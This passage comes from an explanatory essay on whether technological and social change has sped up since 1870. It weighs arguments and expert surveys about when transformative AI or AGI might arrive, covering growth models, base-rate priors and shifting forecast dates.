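He estimates that in every thirty-year period since 1870, about a fifth of the world economy has become five times as productive, while the other four-fifths have improved by about 25%. Average productivity therefore doubles, since 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2. A different fifth changes most each time, although it overlaps with the previous one. Before 1870, he thinks, a fivefold improvement took a century and happened mainly around the English Channel and in parts of North America.

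If DeLong is right, the pace of technological change has been high but roughly steady since 1870, and a sleeper's shock depends on where they wake up. A kitchen becomes unrecognisable within a generation when the household is in the fifth of the economy that is changing. When that fifth is communications and office work, offices change while kitchens stay much the same. This would explain why Krugman's kitchen comparison and the office comparison lead to opposite conclusions about the same years.

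The estimate is a rough worldwide average, so rapid growth in countries that were catching up can obscure a slowdown in the United States. One of DeLong's readers objected that progress over the last thirty years has been more uneven than he suggests. The reader wrote that computing has improved by 35% to 50% a year, while it is hard to see even 0.8% a year elsewhere, especially in transport.

### Ten thousand years and the last sixty

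Over a much longer period, economic growth has clearly accelerated. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied estimates of gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. These estimates rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, which is between 15 and 16 doublings. Evenly spaced doublings would have taken nearly 800 years each, but the latest took only 19.

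Roodman explains the acceleration by a feedback loop. A larger economy can support more people and more research, which produce more ideas, and everyone can use an idea at once. In his simplest example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each, raising them from 2 to 6, and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation.

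In Roodman's main model, without its random shocks, the growth rate equals *a* × *Y*^*B*, where *Y* is the size of the world economy and *a* and *B* are constants. The growth rate is constant if *B* is zero, but if *B* is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and the formula gives infinite output on a definite date. When the model is fitted to the historical estimates, that date is around 2047. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) gets the same median year. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and interprets the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than it looks.

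The model fits the last sixty years badly. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, and Roodman found that the economy has grown more slowly and steadily since 1990 than earlier history would predict. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) also describes faster-than-exponential growth only up to 1973. Using World Bank data for 1960 to 2014, *Mathematics of Predicting Growth* (2015) finds that the economic growth rate was settling towards about 2.5% a year. At that constant rate, the economy would double every 28 years, and the doubling time would no longer get shorter.

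The most likely reason is that families stopped having more children as they got richer. For most of history, more food meant more people, and more people meant more ideas for producing food. After that changed, extra output no longer brought a matching increase in people to have ideas. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* that this is why growth hasn't accelerated since about 1880. If ideas get harder to find, as they have in chip design, the population has to keep growing exponentially to hold economic growth steady. Roodman can't tell whether the recent slowdown is permanent or a pause that will last about a century.

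The long record is also a poor guide to what a sleeper would have noticed before 1800. Most people lived barely above subsistence, so early growth in output mostly reflected population growth.

### Has society changed faster?

Rip van Winkle was confused by a political revolution rather than by new technology, so a fair test should also count social change. Kavanagh and colleagues collected American statistics on population, health, home life, religion, work, wealth and crime, mostly from about 1900 to 2020. They tentatively conclude that society changed more slowly from 1970 to 2020 than from 1920 to 1970.

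Work provides some of the clearest evidence of a slowdown. The mix of occupations has changed less than half as fast in recent years as it did in the 1900s and 1940s, the decades of greatest change. Women's share of the labour force rose from 30% in 1950 to 45% in 1990, but has risen only slightly since. Americans have also become less likely to move to another part of the country since about 1980.

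Religious beliefs in Muncie, Indiana, followed a similar pattern. In 1924, 94% of high-school students there agreed that Christianity was the one true religion and that everyone should convert to it. Only 41% agreed in 1977, and 42% in 1999. Someone who fell asleep in 1977 and woke in 1999 would have found almost no change in this belief among teenagers, unlike someone who slept from 1924 to 1977.

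Some changes came later. Acceptance of sex between adults of the same sex stayed in the low teens until about 1993, then rose to 44% by 2012. The share of Americans with no religion rose from 2% in 1948 to 21% in 2019, and income inequality has grown since about 1980. Someone who cares most about one of these changes might reasonably reject the overall conclusion.

Kavanagh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't combine their indicators into one measure, because there is no meaningful way to add the divorce rate to life expectancy. Statistics also can't capture much of what people value in art, manners or belief. A different selection of indicators could give a different answer. They deliberately left out technology, so their evidence can't show whether the internet changed daily life more than the car did.

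Several of their indicators also measure upheaval rather than lasting change. For example, they treat the swings in unemployment during the Depression as a sign of rapid social change. People who lived through the 1930s would agree, but someone who slept from 1925 to 1955 would have missed the Depression. The median age at marriage is now about the same as in the late 1800s, although it was different in between, so a sleeper who compared only those two dates would see no change in it.

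Noah Smith's claim that the internet transformed how people socialise is harder to test with these figures. Kavanagh and colleagues cite the sociologist Claude Fischer, who found that Americans changed some of the ways they kept in touch between 1970 and 2010, but remained about as close to their family and friends and received about as much support from them. Fischer's comparison ends three years after the iPhone went on sale, before most of the change Smith describes.

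## From the pace of the past to the arrival of transformative AI

Rip van Winkle comparisons give a rough idea of how fast technology has been changing, but they don't show how much further it has to go before AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Estimating when that will happen requires knowing both. People still use the pace of past change to argue that transformative AI is close, that it is decades away, or that anyone who expects it soon is probably fooling themselves.

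### Accelerating history

The argument for an early arrival has three premises:

- the pace of technological change has been rising for a long time;
- it will keep rising;
- transformative AI is near enough that this rising pace will bring it within a few decades.

Kurzweil and Urban reason roughly like this, and the idea of acceleration remains popular. Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, describes many technological revolutions "firing at once" and a "compounding acceleration".

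In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, the essayist Freddie deBoer accepts Gordon's account of a slowdown after 1970 and so doubts that the pace will keep rising. He points out that Apollo 17 flew to the Moon fifteen years after Sputnik, the first satellite, and that the iPhone 14 came fifteen years after the first iPhone. He argues that if progress has already slowed this much, it may well slow further.

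Believers in acceleration can reply that a slow half-century could be a pause, since Roodman's estimates of world output show growth speeding up over ten thousand years. But even if it is, someone who expects transformative AI by 2050 because history accelerates must also expect the pace to pick up well before then, and the long record gives no particular reason to think it will.

The historical record also contains few changes as large as transformative AI. The usual examples are the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, which began roughly 12,000 years apart. Two events have only one gap between them, so they can't show that the gaps are getting shorter. Adding AI as a third event creates a second, much shorter gap, but it assumes the conclusion. A longer list of milestones has more gaps, but the result then depends on which milestones the compiler chose.

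Technological change as a whole could accelerate without bringing transformative AI any closer. This might well happen if medicine began to advance five times as fast while computing stood still.

### What Kahn and Wiener expected by 2000

In 1967, Kahn and Wiener listed innovations that would "almost certainly" arrive before the end of the century. Kay checked their forecasts against the world of the late 1990s, and the results show that the general pace of change can be a poor guide to when particular inventions will arrive.

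In transport, they expected giant supersonic jets, super helicopters and travel between planets, which extended a real trend. In 1939 people normally crossed the Atlantic by liner, and thirty years later a jet took six hours. If the liner took five days, the jet was 20 times as fast, and the same improvement over the next thirty years would have cut the crossing to 18 minutes. Kay found more comfortable seats and friendlier flight attendants by 1999, but no comparable gain in speed.

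Progress in other fields also fell short of expectations. Kahn and Wiener expected power to be generated in new ways and road vehicles to run on batteries or fuel cells, but at the end of the century most power still came from fossil fuels and cars still burned petrol. There were also no undersea colonies, and no artificial moons lighting cities.

Richard Albright graded Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in 2002 and found that the ones on computing and communications were the most accurate. Yet Kahn and Wiener missed miniaturisation. They thought people would use terminals connected to a huge central computer, and did not foresee that processing would become cheap enough for people to own computers.

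Kay concludes that someone who assumed the pace of change in 1966 would continue would have expected too much progress in new materials, transport, medicines and ways of living, and too little only in electronics. AI depends on electronics, so believers in acceleration could say this supports their view. But their forecast would then rest on the trend in computing, not on the history of kitchens, aeroplanes and antibiotics. They would also have to allow for surprises like the personal computer, since a forecaster can know how fast a technology improves without knowing how people will use it.

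One set of forecasts is a small sample, and Kahn and Wiener wrote near the end of a period of unusually fast change. In 1900, 3% of American homes had electric light, and someone who extrapolated from the pace of household change at that time would probably have predicted too little change.

### Forty years for electricity

The case for a slow transformation starts from how long people take to put inventions to use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to affect society as earlier technologies did, through products that people and organisations have to learn to use. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor.

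Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, take programming as an example. Large language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals who build simple apps with it are early adopters. In the last stage, adaptation, society changes to make full use of the technology. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a jump in model quality need not produce a jump in the models' effects. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social transformation to take decades, which they offer as the median outcome without assigning probabilities.

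Some of their evidence comes from attempts to use AI where mistakes are dangerous. According to the British magazine Prospect, they studied hospital tools that are meant to predict conditions such as sepsis but often fail in real use. Self-driving cars also took much longer than people expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

Satell (2026), in *Despite the Hype, Innovation Isn't Getting Any Faster. Here's Why*, describes a similar pattern with electricity. Edison's first power station opened in 1882 and had more than 500 customers by 1884, but the economist Paul David found that electricity had no measurable effect on the American economy until the early 1920s. Electric light alone did little for output. The large gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Penicillin took more than fifteen years to go from Alexander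 Fleming's discovery to commercial sale, because his mould secretion was unstable, nobody could produce it in quantity, and a second team had to turn it into a treatment.

Satell adds that American productivity is growing at about its post-war average rate, and more slowly than it did between 1947 and 1970. But he also says that inventions take decades to affect productivity figures. Electricity would have had little effect on them by 1900, 18 years after Edison opened his power station, and AI may have had equally little effect so far.

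Slow diffusion is much better evidence that AI's effects will be gradual than that transformative AI is far away. Suppose someone in 1850 wanted to predict when electricity would transform the economy. It would have helped to know that productivity would rise forty years after the first power station opened, but they could not have worked out from diffusion that the station was 32 years away. Similarly, someone can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about hospitals and still think that AI able to do most human work will exist in five years, or in fifty.

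The historian and novelist Ada Palmer also thinks in decades, but questions whether AI is a new revolution. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row*, by Liu, Palmer and Erkers, Palmer recalls people in Silicon Valley asking whether they have had six revolutions as important as the printing press, ten years apart. Palmer answers that they are having one, the computer revolution, and that the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone, social media and generative AI are stages of it, much as pamphlets and eventually newspapers were later stages of the print revolution.

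Palmer groups into one revolution the same inventions that the people who ask the question count as six, and one headline for Sidley's column refers to 19 "Gutenberg moments". Anyone who thinks revolutions are coming faster therefore has to say how they count them. If Palmer is right, the arrival of chatbots only about fifteen years after the smartphone doesn't show that the gaps between revolutions are shrinking. Her view doesn't make AI less important, because a late stage of a revolution can matter more than an early one. The newspaper, a late result of the printing press, probably changed politics more than the first printed books did.

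#### Why AI might spread faster

Some workplaces are ready for AI in a way that factories weren't ready for electricity. The novelist Ken Liu, interviewed alongside Palmer, says that customer service workers were respected professionals forty years ago, but companies then turned their work into scripts. Replacing a person who reads from a script with a language model is not very difficult. Liu is criticising what employers did to the job, but his example also suggests that some offices have already gone through the slow reorganisation.

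AI may also be able to do some of the reorganising. People had to redesign factories to make use of electricity, but a capable AI system might rewrite a company's software, train its staff and find out where they get stuck. Almost all the evidence on adoption lags comes from inventions that could not help with their own adoption.

Another objection is that the AI industry itself may be the most important early user of AI. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, raises the possibility that nobody can develop human-level AI while isolated from the real world. If developers need years of experience from hospitals, courts and factories, slow adoption there will delay the technology as well as its effects. But if they can improve AI mainly in their own laboratories, a cautious hospital will delay only its own use of AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay,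 argues that superintelligent AI would bring tremendous changes, and that people like the word "normal" partly because they want it to be true.

Narayanan (2026) partly accepts this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying the framework is right "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't expect anything a company achieves in its laboratory to suddenly put everyone out of work. He also says that he and Kapoor regard AI as transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They therefore expect transformative AI by the usual definition, and they disagree with people who expect rapid change mostly about how long the transformation will take.

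The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks it could take a century for most people to feel that impact, and that fewer than five of those years have passed. Lambert argues that AI has so far given most people few tangible new goods, and that society resists change more than it did in earlier revolutions. A century would still be quick compared with the spread of farming.

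### One lifetime in 300,000 years

People in many periods have believed they were living at a turning point, and most people find their own time unusually important. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer uses this to argue against expecting AI to transform the world soon. He adapts the cosmological principle that people on Earth don't occupy a privileged position in the universe, arguing that people should also assume they don't live in a particularly important period.

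deBoer takes 300,000 years as a conservative figure for the span of human existence, including 50,000 years still to come. He says that a 100-year life covers 0.33% of that span, but the correct figure is 0.033%, which strengthens his point. He then asks how likely it is that one such lifetime contains the most important period in history, especially when people are psychologically inclined to think that theirs does. He accepts that special times can occur, but says that claiming to live in one requires extraordinary evidence.

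Scott Alexander, whom deBoer had criticized by name, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. Alexander thinks deBoer's calculation is right for asteroid strikes, which are about equally likely in any century, but wrong for inventions, because a century with billions of people and modern laboratories produces far more of them than a century in the Stone Age. He argues that a person's chance of living through the greatest invention so far should depend on how much of all progress so far has happened during their life.

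World output was about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born and is about $120 trillion now. The increase of $80 trillion is about 66% of today's total, so on this measure two-thirds of all economic progress has happened in his lifetime. Alexander prefers a proportional measure, on which going from 10 bushels of corn to 100 counts for more than going from 10,000 to 10,100. He estimates the share in several ways:

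| What the chance is spread over | Share within deBoer's lifetime |
|---|---|
| Calendar time, over 300,000 years | 0.03% |
| Everyone who has ever lived | about 7% |
| Proportional growth in total factor productivity | about 15% |
| Proportional growth in world output | about 20% |
| Absolute growth in total factor productivity | about 35% |
| Absolute growth in world output | about 66% |

The 7% is the share of all humans in history who are alive today. Alexander settles on a 15% chance that the most exciting advance so far falls within deBoer's lifetime. The economist Robin Hanson defines a "singularity" as an economic change as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Since there have been two, Alexander doubles the 15% and gets about a 30% chance that another will happen within a lifetime.

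The 66% figure is less impressive than it looks. If output had tripled in every lifetime, every old person in history could have said that two-thirds of all economic progress had happened since they were born. deBoer similarly objects that, by Alexander's reasoning, someone in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much reason to think their times were extraordinary. Alexander could agree, because they were living through the Industrial Revolution or Gordon's special century.

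The proportional figure depends on when the count begins. A tripling is 20% of all proportional growth only if output has tripled five times, a 243-fold increase from a starting level of about $0.5 trillion a year. Roodman's estimates start in 10,000 BCE and include between 15 and 16 doublings, which makes one tripling only about 10% of the total. Alexander's method also assumes that the next lifetime will contain about as much progress as deBoer's, so the chance falls if growth slows.

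deBoer replies that it has slowed already, and supports this in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* with his own pair of sleepers. One goes from 1910 to 1960 and the other from 1960 to 2010. In the 1910s about 15% of American babies died in their first year. By 1960 the rate was 2.6%, and by 2010 it was 0.6%. The first sleeper misses a fall of about 12 percentage points and the second a fall of two. As a ratio, the difference is much smaller, since the death rate fell by a factor of nearly six in the first interval and more than four in the second.

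But the slowdown is an awkward argument for someone who wants people to doubt that their times are special. Gordon's special century covers about 0.033% of deBoer's 300,000 years, and Sumner's grandmother spent her whole life in it. If she had claimed to be living through the fastest change in history, she would have been right on deBoer's account, even though the Copernican principle implies that she should have been extremely sceptical. He can answer that she had extraordinary evidence. In that case, people who expect transformative AI should also be judged on their evidence, and the 300,000 years matter little to that judgement.

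One of deBoer's readers compared the principle to reassuring passengers, just after their plane has lost a wing, that only about one flight in ten million crashes. The reader was thinking of nuclear weapons, but the comparison applies whenever people have specific information about their own period.

#### A wager on normality

deBoer later offered Alexander a bet that the American economy would remain basically normal until February 2029. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes his reason for choosing economic measures, which is that nobody can argue about them as they argue about the meaning of "singularity". zeshen, a contributor to an online forum, lists some of the conditions. For deBoer to win, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and real GDP must be no more than 35% above its level in February 2026 and no more than 30% below it. Output per hour must not grow by more than 8% in any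 year or 20% over the three years. No broad category of occupation may lose half of its jobs. zeshen would take deBoer's side on everything except this last condition, since some categories are small.

The bet's conditions leave room for a great deal of change. By Gordon's figures, output per hour grew by 2.82% a year between 1920 and 1970, the fastest half-century of growth in American history. Even if it grew at twice that rate for three years, rising by about 18%, deBoer would still meet his condition. The bet is a fair test of whether AI causes an economic upheaval by 2029, but not of whether the pace of change has risen in a more ordinary way or whether transformative AI will arrive in the 2030s.

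### Starting from a base rate

Forecasters often begin with a *base rate*, which is how often events of a given kind have happened before. For changes as large as the Industrial Revolution, the base rate depends heavily on the unit used to measure history. Two such changes in 300,000 years is a rate of less than 0.1% per century. Alexander uses the same two events and gets about 30% per lifetime, because he measures history by progress instead of years.

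Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) developed a more careful version for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. AGI differs from transformative AI because it could exist for some time before it transformed anything. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the method treats the development of AGI as a series of trials that each succeed or fail. In the simplest version, each year of AI research is one trial.

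Forecasters don't know the chance of success in each year, so they make a first guess and lower it a little after every failure. Let *p* be the chance of success in the first year. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(1/*p* + *n*). With *p* = 1/300 and *n* = 70, this is 1/370. A forecaster would get the same estimate by counting one success in 300 imaginary years and then adding 70 real years without success.

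To find the chance that AGI does not arrive in the next *m* years, the forecaster multiplies together the chances of failure in each of them:

(*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1) × (*b* + *n* + 1)/(*b* + *n* + 2) × … × (*b* + *n* + *m* − 1)/(*b* + *n* + *m*)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*). For *p* = 1/300, *b* is 299. After 70 years without AGI, the chance of no AGI in the next ten is 369/379, or 97.4%, so the chance of AGI in that time is about 2.6%. The 70 years run from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field, to 2026.

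| Chance of success in the first year | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4% | 12.3% | 41% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 23% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 12% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 4% |

The method requires a guess at the chance of success in the first year, which nobody can observe. A reader of the same summary on LessWrong called the method useless for this reason, doubting that a "first trial" has any clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. The table partly supports the complaint, because the ten-year figure ranges from 0.9% to 12.3% depending on the guess. The method still rules out some opinions. Even someone who in 1956 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year should, on this evidence alone, give it only about 12% for the coming decade.

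Davidson also tried other definitions of a trial, such as a year of one researcher's work or a given increase in the computing power used to develop AI. The definition matters because AI research has grown so much. Suppose the next ten years will bring as much research as all the years so far, and that the first guess carries as much weight as all the past failures. Then *b*, *n* and *m* are equal, so the chance of failure over the decade is 2/3 and the chance of success is 1/3. Davidson combined the different versions in 2021 and reached a central estimate of about 8% for AGI arriving by 2036, with plausible assumptions giving anything from 1% to 18%.

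A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's introduction to the work, gave a reason to expect AGI sooner. More people wonder when AGI will arrive as it gets closer, so a randomly chosen person who wonders about this probably lives close to its arrival. If the number of such people doubles every five years, about half of all those who ever wonder will do so in the last five years before AGI. This reverses deBoer's argument but has a similar weakness, since anyone who used it during an earlier surge of interest in AI would have concluded that AGI was only a few years away.

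#### When direct evidence matters more

The formula has one input from history, the number of years without success. It treats a year in which AI researchers learned nothing the same as a year in which they made most of the progress needed. Someone who applied it to a bridge under construction would become slightly more pessimistic every day it remained unfinished, even as the two halves were about to meet. Most people would instead judge by how much of the bridge had been built.

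Suppose that forecasters start with the 2.6% chance of AGI in the next ten years, then learn something about current AI systems that is 50 times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away than if it is further off. The odds of arrival rise from 10:369 to 500:369, a probability of about 58%. Forecasters who started with 5.6% would end at about 75%. Evidence this strong matters far more than the choice between the two starting points. If the evidence were only twice as likely when AGI was near, the probabilities would rise to about 5% and 11%, and the starting point would still matter a good deal.

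Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a newborn who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward. The chance that a random person is born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but this newborn should disregard that figure.

The disagreement is therefore about how much weight to give the evidence from AI systems. Narayanan says AI is advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, so sceptics and believers agree on some of the facts. A believer thinks such progress would be surprising if AGI were still fifty years away. A sceptic may think it would happen whether or not AGI were close, because programs, unlike most human work, are easy to check. Estimating how strange 2015 would look to someone from 1950 can't settle this disagreement.

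### A century in a decade

All the arguments so far use the past pace of change to predict when AI will arrive. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at the non-profit Forethought, instead consider how AI could affect the pace of change. They argue that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade.

The case for much faster technological progress depends on AI becoming able to do the work of human researchers. Progress requires research effort, and the number of skilled human researchers grows slowly. Once AI can do this work, the total effort can grow as fast as companies improve the systems and build computers to run them. If enough of that effort turns into new technology, progress speeds up dramatically.

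MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The first Moon landing would have happened in 1929, and the first atomic bomb would have come about eight months after the discovery of nuclear fission. At that pace, Murphy's sleepers could have missed 65 years of progress by sleeping for six and a half years.

This conditional claim describes what would happen after AI could do most research, but not when AI could reach that point, which might be in three years or in sixty. Anyone who wants a date has to estimate it from measurements of what AI systems can do.

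But the claim weakens one common argument against transformative AI. If technological change slowed after 1970 because new ideas became harder to find faster than human research effort grew, the slow half-century would be no reason to expect slow progress once AI could do research. New ideas would still get harder to find, so making progress ten times as fast would probably take far more than ten times the effort.

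Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object that something other than research effort often limits progress. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people who predict a compressed century, including many heads of AI companies, ignore the organisations, rules and habits that slow down new technologies. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up the search for drugs, but clinical trials take years.

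Suppose a new drug takes four years of laboratory work and eight years of trials and approval. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4. Even if the laboratory work took no time, the drug would still take eight years. Developing the drug ten times as fast would also require faster trials and approval. Kapoor and his co-authors think the analysis should start with these slower stages. They want to know whether regulators could safely approve drugs faster, and what prevents researchers from doing more of the testing on computers.

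However, MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim is about how much progress happens in a decade, and trials can run in parallel. If AI finds ten times as many good drugs, and there are enough hospitals and volunteers to test them all at once, ten times as many will reach patients each year after the first eight years. A sleeper who woke at the end of those eight years would find few new medicines, but ten years later there would be a century's worth.

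## Judging the pace of AI from inside the field and from daily life

AI researchers have watched their technology change, so they can judge its pace without imagining a sleeper. Robin Hanson worked in the field from 1985 to 1993 and went back to one of its conferences in 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that over the previous twenty years AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities, at least in the probability-related work he knew best. He had noticed no acceleration. Others at the conference who had spent twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

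Over the next five years Hanson put the question to experts he met at workshops and talks. The research group AI Impacts, in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), lists their answers. Dividing twenty years by the share covered gives the time needed for the whole distance, and so a date:

| Expert and year of answer | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Years for the whole distance | Implied date of human level |
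|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 400 | 2392 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 200 | 2192 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 100 | 2093 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 200 | 2196 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | 400 | 2396 |

By 2012, twenty of the 400 years for Mitchell's field had passed, leaving 380 and putting the end date at 2392. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, a later analysis of all the answers, also gives a median date of 2392. Hanson concluded more loosely that there was "at least a century to go", and perhaps a great many centuries.

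### Why the division failed

The division assumes that a field covers the same share of the distance every year. If the total distance covered instead doubled every four years, a field that had come 5% of the way would need only about 17 more years.

A constant pace may also require an implausible amount of computing power. The computing power available for AI research grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years to 2012. If each further 5% of progress took another thousandfold increase, the remaining 95% would take nineteen such increases, or a factor of 10^57. No physical computer could supply that, and evolution produced human brains with far less computation. Anyone who thinks computing power limits progress should therefore expect later increases to achieve more than earlier ones did. Someone who thinks a lack of good ideas limits progress can reject this calculation, but has no particular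 reason to expect ideas to come at a constant rate either.

Progress has outpaced the estimates most clearly in language. In 2012, the demonstration that most impressed Hanson was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges found 27% of its sentences true and 8% relevant to what the video mainly showed. Commercial models now routinely describe videos, and they write and translate well enough that Cardie's implied date of 2093 looks decades too late. Long estimates have held up better in robotics.

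Hanson asked people to judge their field as they had conceived it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight people can define a field around whatever succeeded. This was a sensible precaution, but it left out progress made outside the field. For example, researchers in knowledge representation might cover 10% of the distance to their goal in twenty years with their own methods, while a neural network trained on text comes to do much of what they had been trying to do.

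Among his later respondents, Kautz and Legault reported acceleration in the previous five years, and the data analyst David Kelley reported it in the previous two or three. An average over twenty years hides this. If six of Kautz's ten percentage points had come in the last five years, the recent pace would have been 1.2 points a year, and the remaining 90 points would take 75 years at that pace instead of 180.

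### Faster in the second half of a career

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2016 survey of a much larger group, 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of those asked about acceleration, 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and only 10% said the first half.

The respondents' median career was just six years, so a typical respondent was comparing 2010 to 2013 with 2013 to 2016. Their answers are therefore evidence of a burst during the rise of deep learning rather than of a long acceleration. They could also be skewed because people may remember recent results more easily.

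The survey also asked how much of the distance to human level each field had covered since the respondent joined it. AI Impacts applied Hanson's division to the answers. Counting from 2020, the median time left was 24 years for people with less than ten years in their field, but 142 years for those with at least twenty, a group of only eight people.

Real acceleration could produce this gap. Suppose a field stood still for fifteen years and then covered 10% of the distance in five. Someone who joined at the start of the burst would report 10% in five years, which implies another 45 years at that rate, while a colleague with twenty years' experience would report 10% in twenty years, which implies another 180. Both reports would be accurate. But the same gap would appear if newcomers overrated the progress made during their own short careers, and AI Impacts leaves both explanations open.

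Most of the AI veterans Hanson asked in 2012 saw no acceleration in the recent past, even though they remembered it too. This is some evidence that recency isn't the whole explanation. However, they mostly worked in other parts of AI. Machine-learning conferences attract people to whatever is advancing quickly, and researchers whose fields have stalled are less likely to publish there.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) repeated the question in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. This time respondents had worked in their area for a median of five years, and most again said progress had been faster in the second half of that period. If both groups were right, machine learning sped up around 2013 and again around 2021. A persistent bias towards recent progress would produce the same two results, so measuring the systems would be a better test than another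 survey.

### How the expected dates moved

In the surveys, some respondents also estimated when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Others answered a nearly identical question about every *occupation*.

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, so the researchers seem to have changed their minds because of the same events that surprised everyone else. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from 2019, in which the date was also 2060. That survey included some of the people from 2016, whose combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the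 change to mean much.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus changed their estimates more. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), their median date for the first general AI system moved forward 22 years, from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 by June 2025. The criteria for such a system were easier to meet than being able to do every task.

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can shift forecasts as much as a year of AI news. In 2023, researchers who named the year in which they saw a 50% chance of success put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Both groups expected AI sooner than the combined forecast from 2022, so forecasts did move earlier, but by an uncertain amount. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that the published dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve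 to each person's answers and combine the curves.

The gap of nearly seventy years between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is stranger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the later date, for occupations, as covering economic deployment as well as capability. Yet respondents in 2023 were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues suspect that some considered adoption anyway. If so, those respondents switched between two measures of change without noticing.

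Many researchers also had a poor idea of what AI could already do. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts for specific milestones. An AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 panel expected this to happen in 2027. Judges decided that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five more milestones that the panel had predicted were four to ten years away.

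Alexander suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable and add it to the current date. He cites Platt's Law, the observation that forecasters always put transformative AI about thirty years away. In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have if respondents had simply kept the same number of years. Someone who forecasts like this can be repeatedly surprised even if AI improves at a constant pace.

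Mathematics provides the plainest example. In 2023 researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that in December 2024 over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems 21 months later, in September 2026, and Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

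Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. One of his mistakes was to treat gains as absolute when progress was roughly proportional. He missed that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark could be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Hanson's division is a more extreme version of the same mistake.

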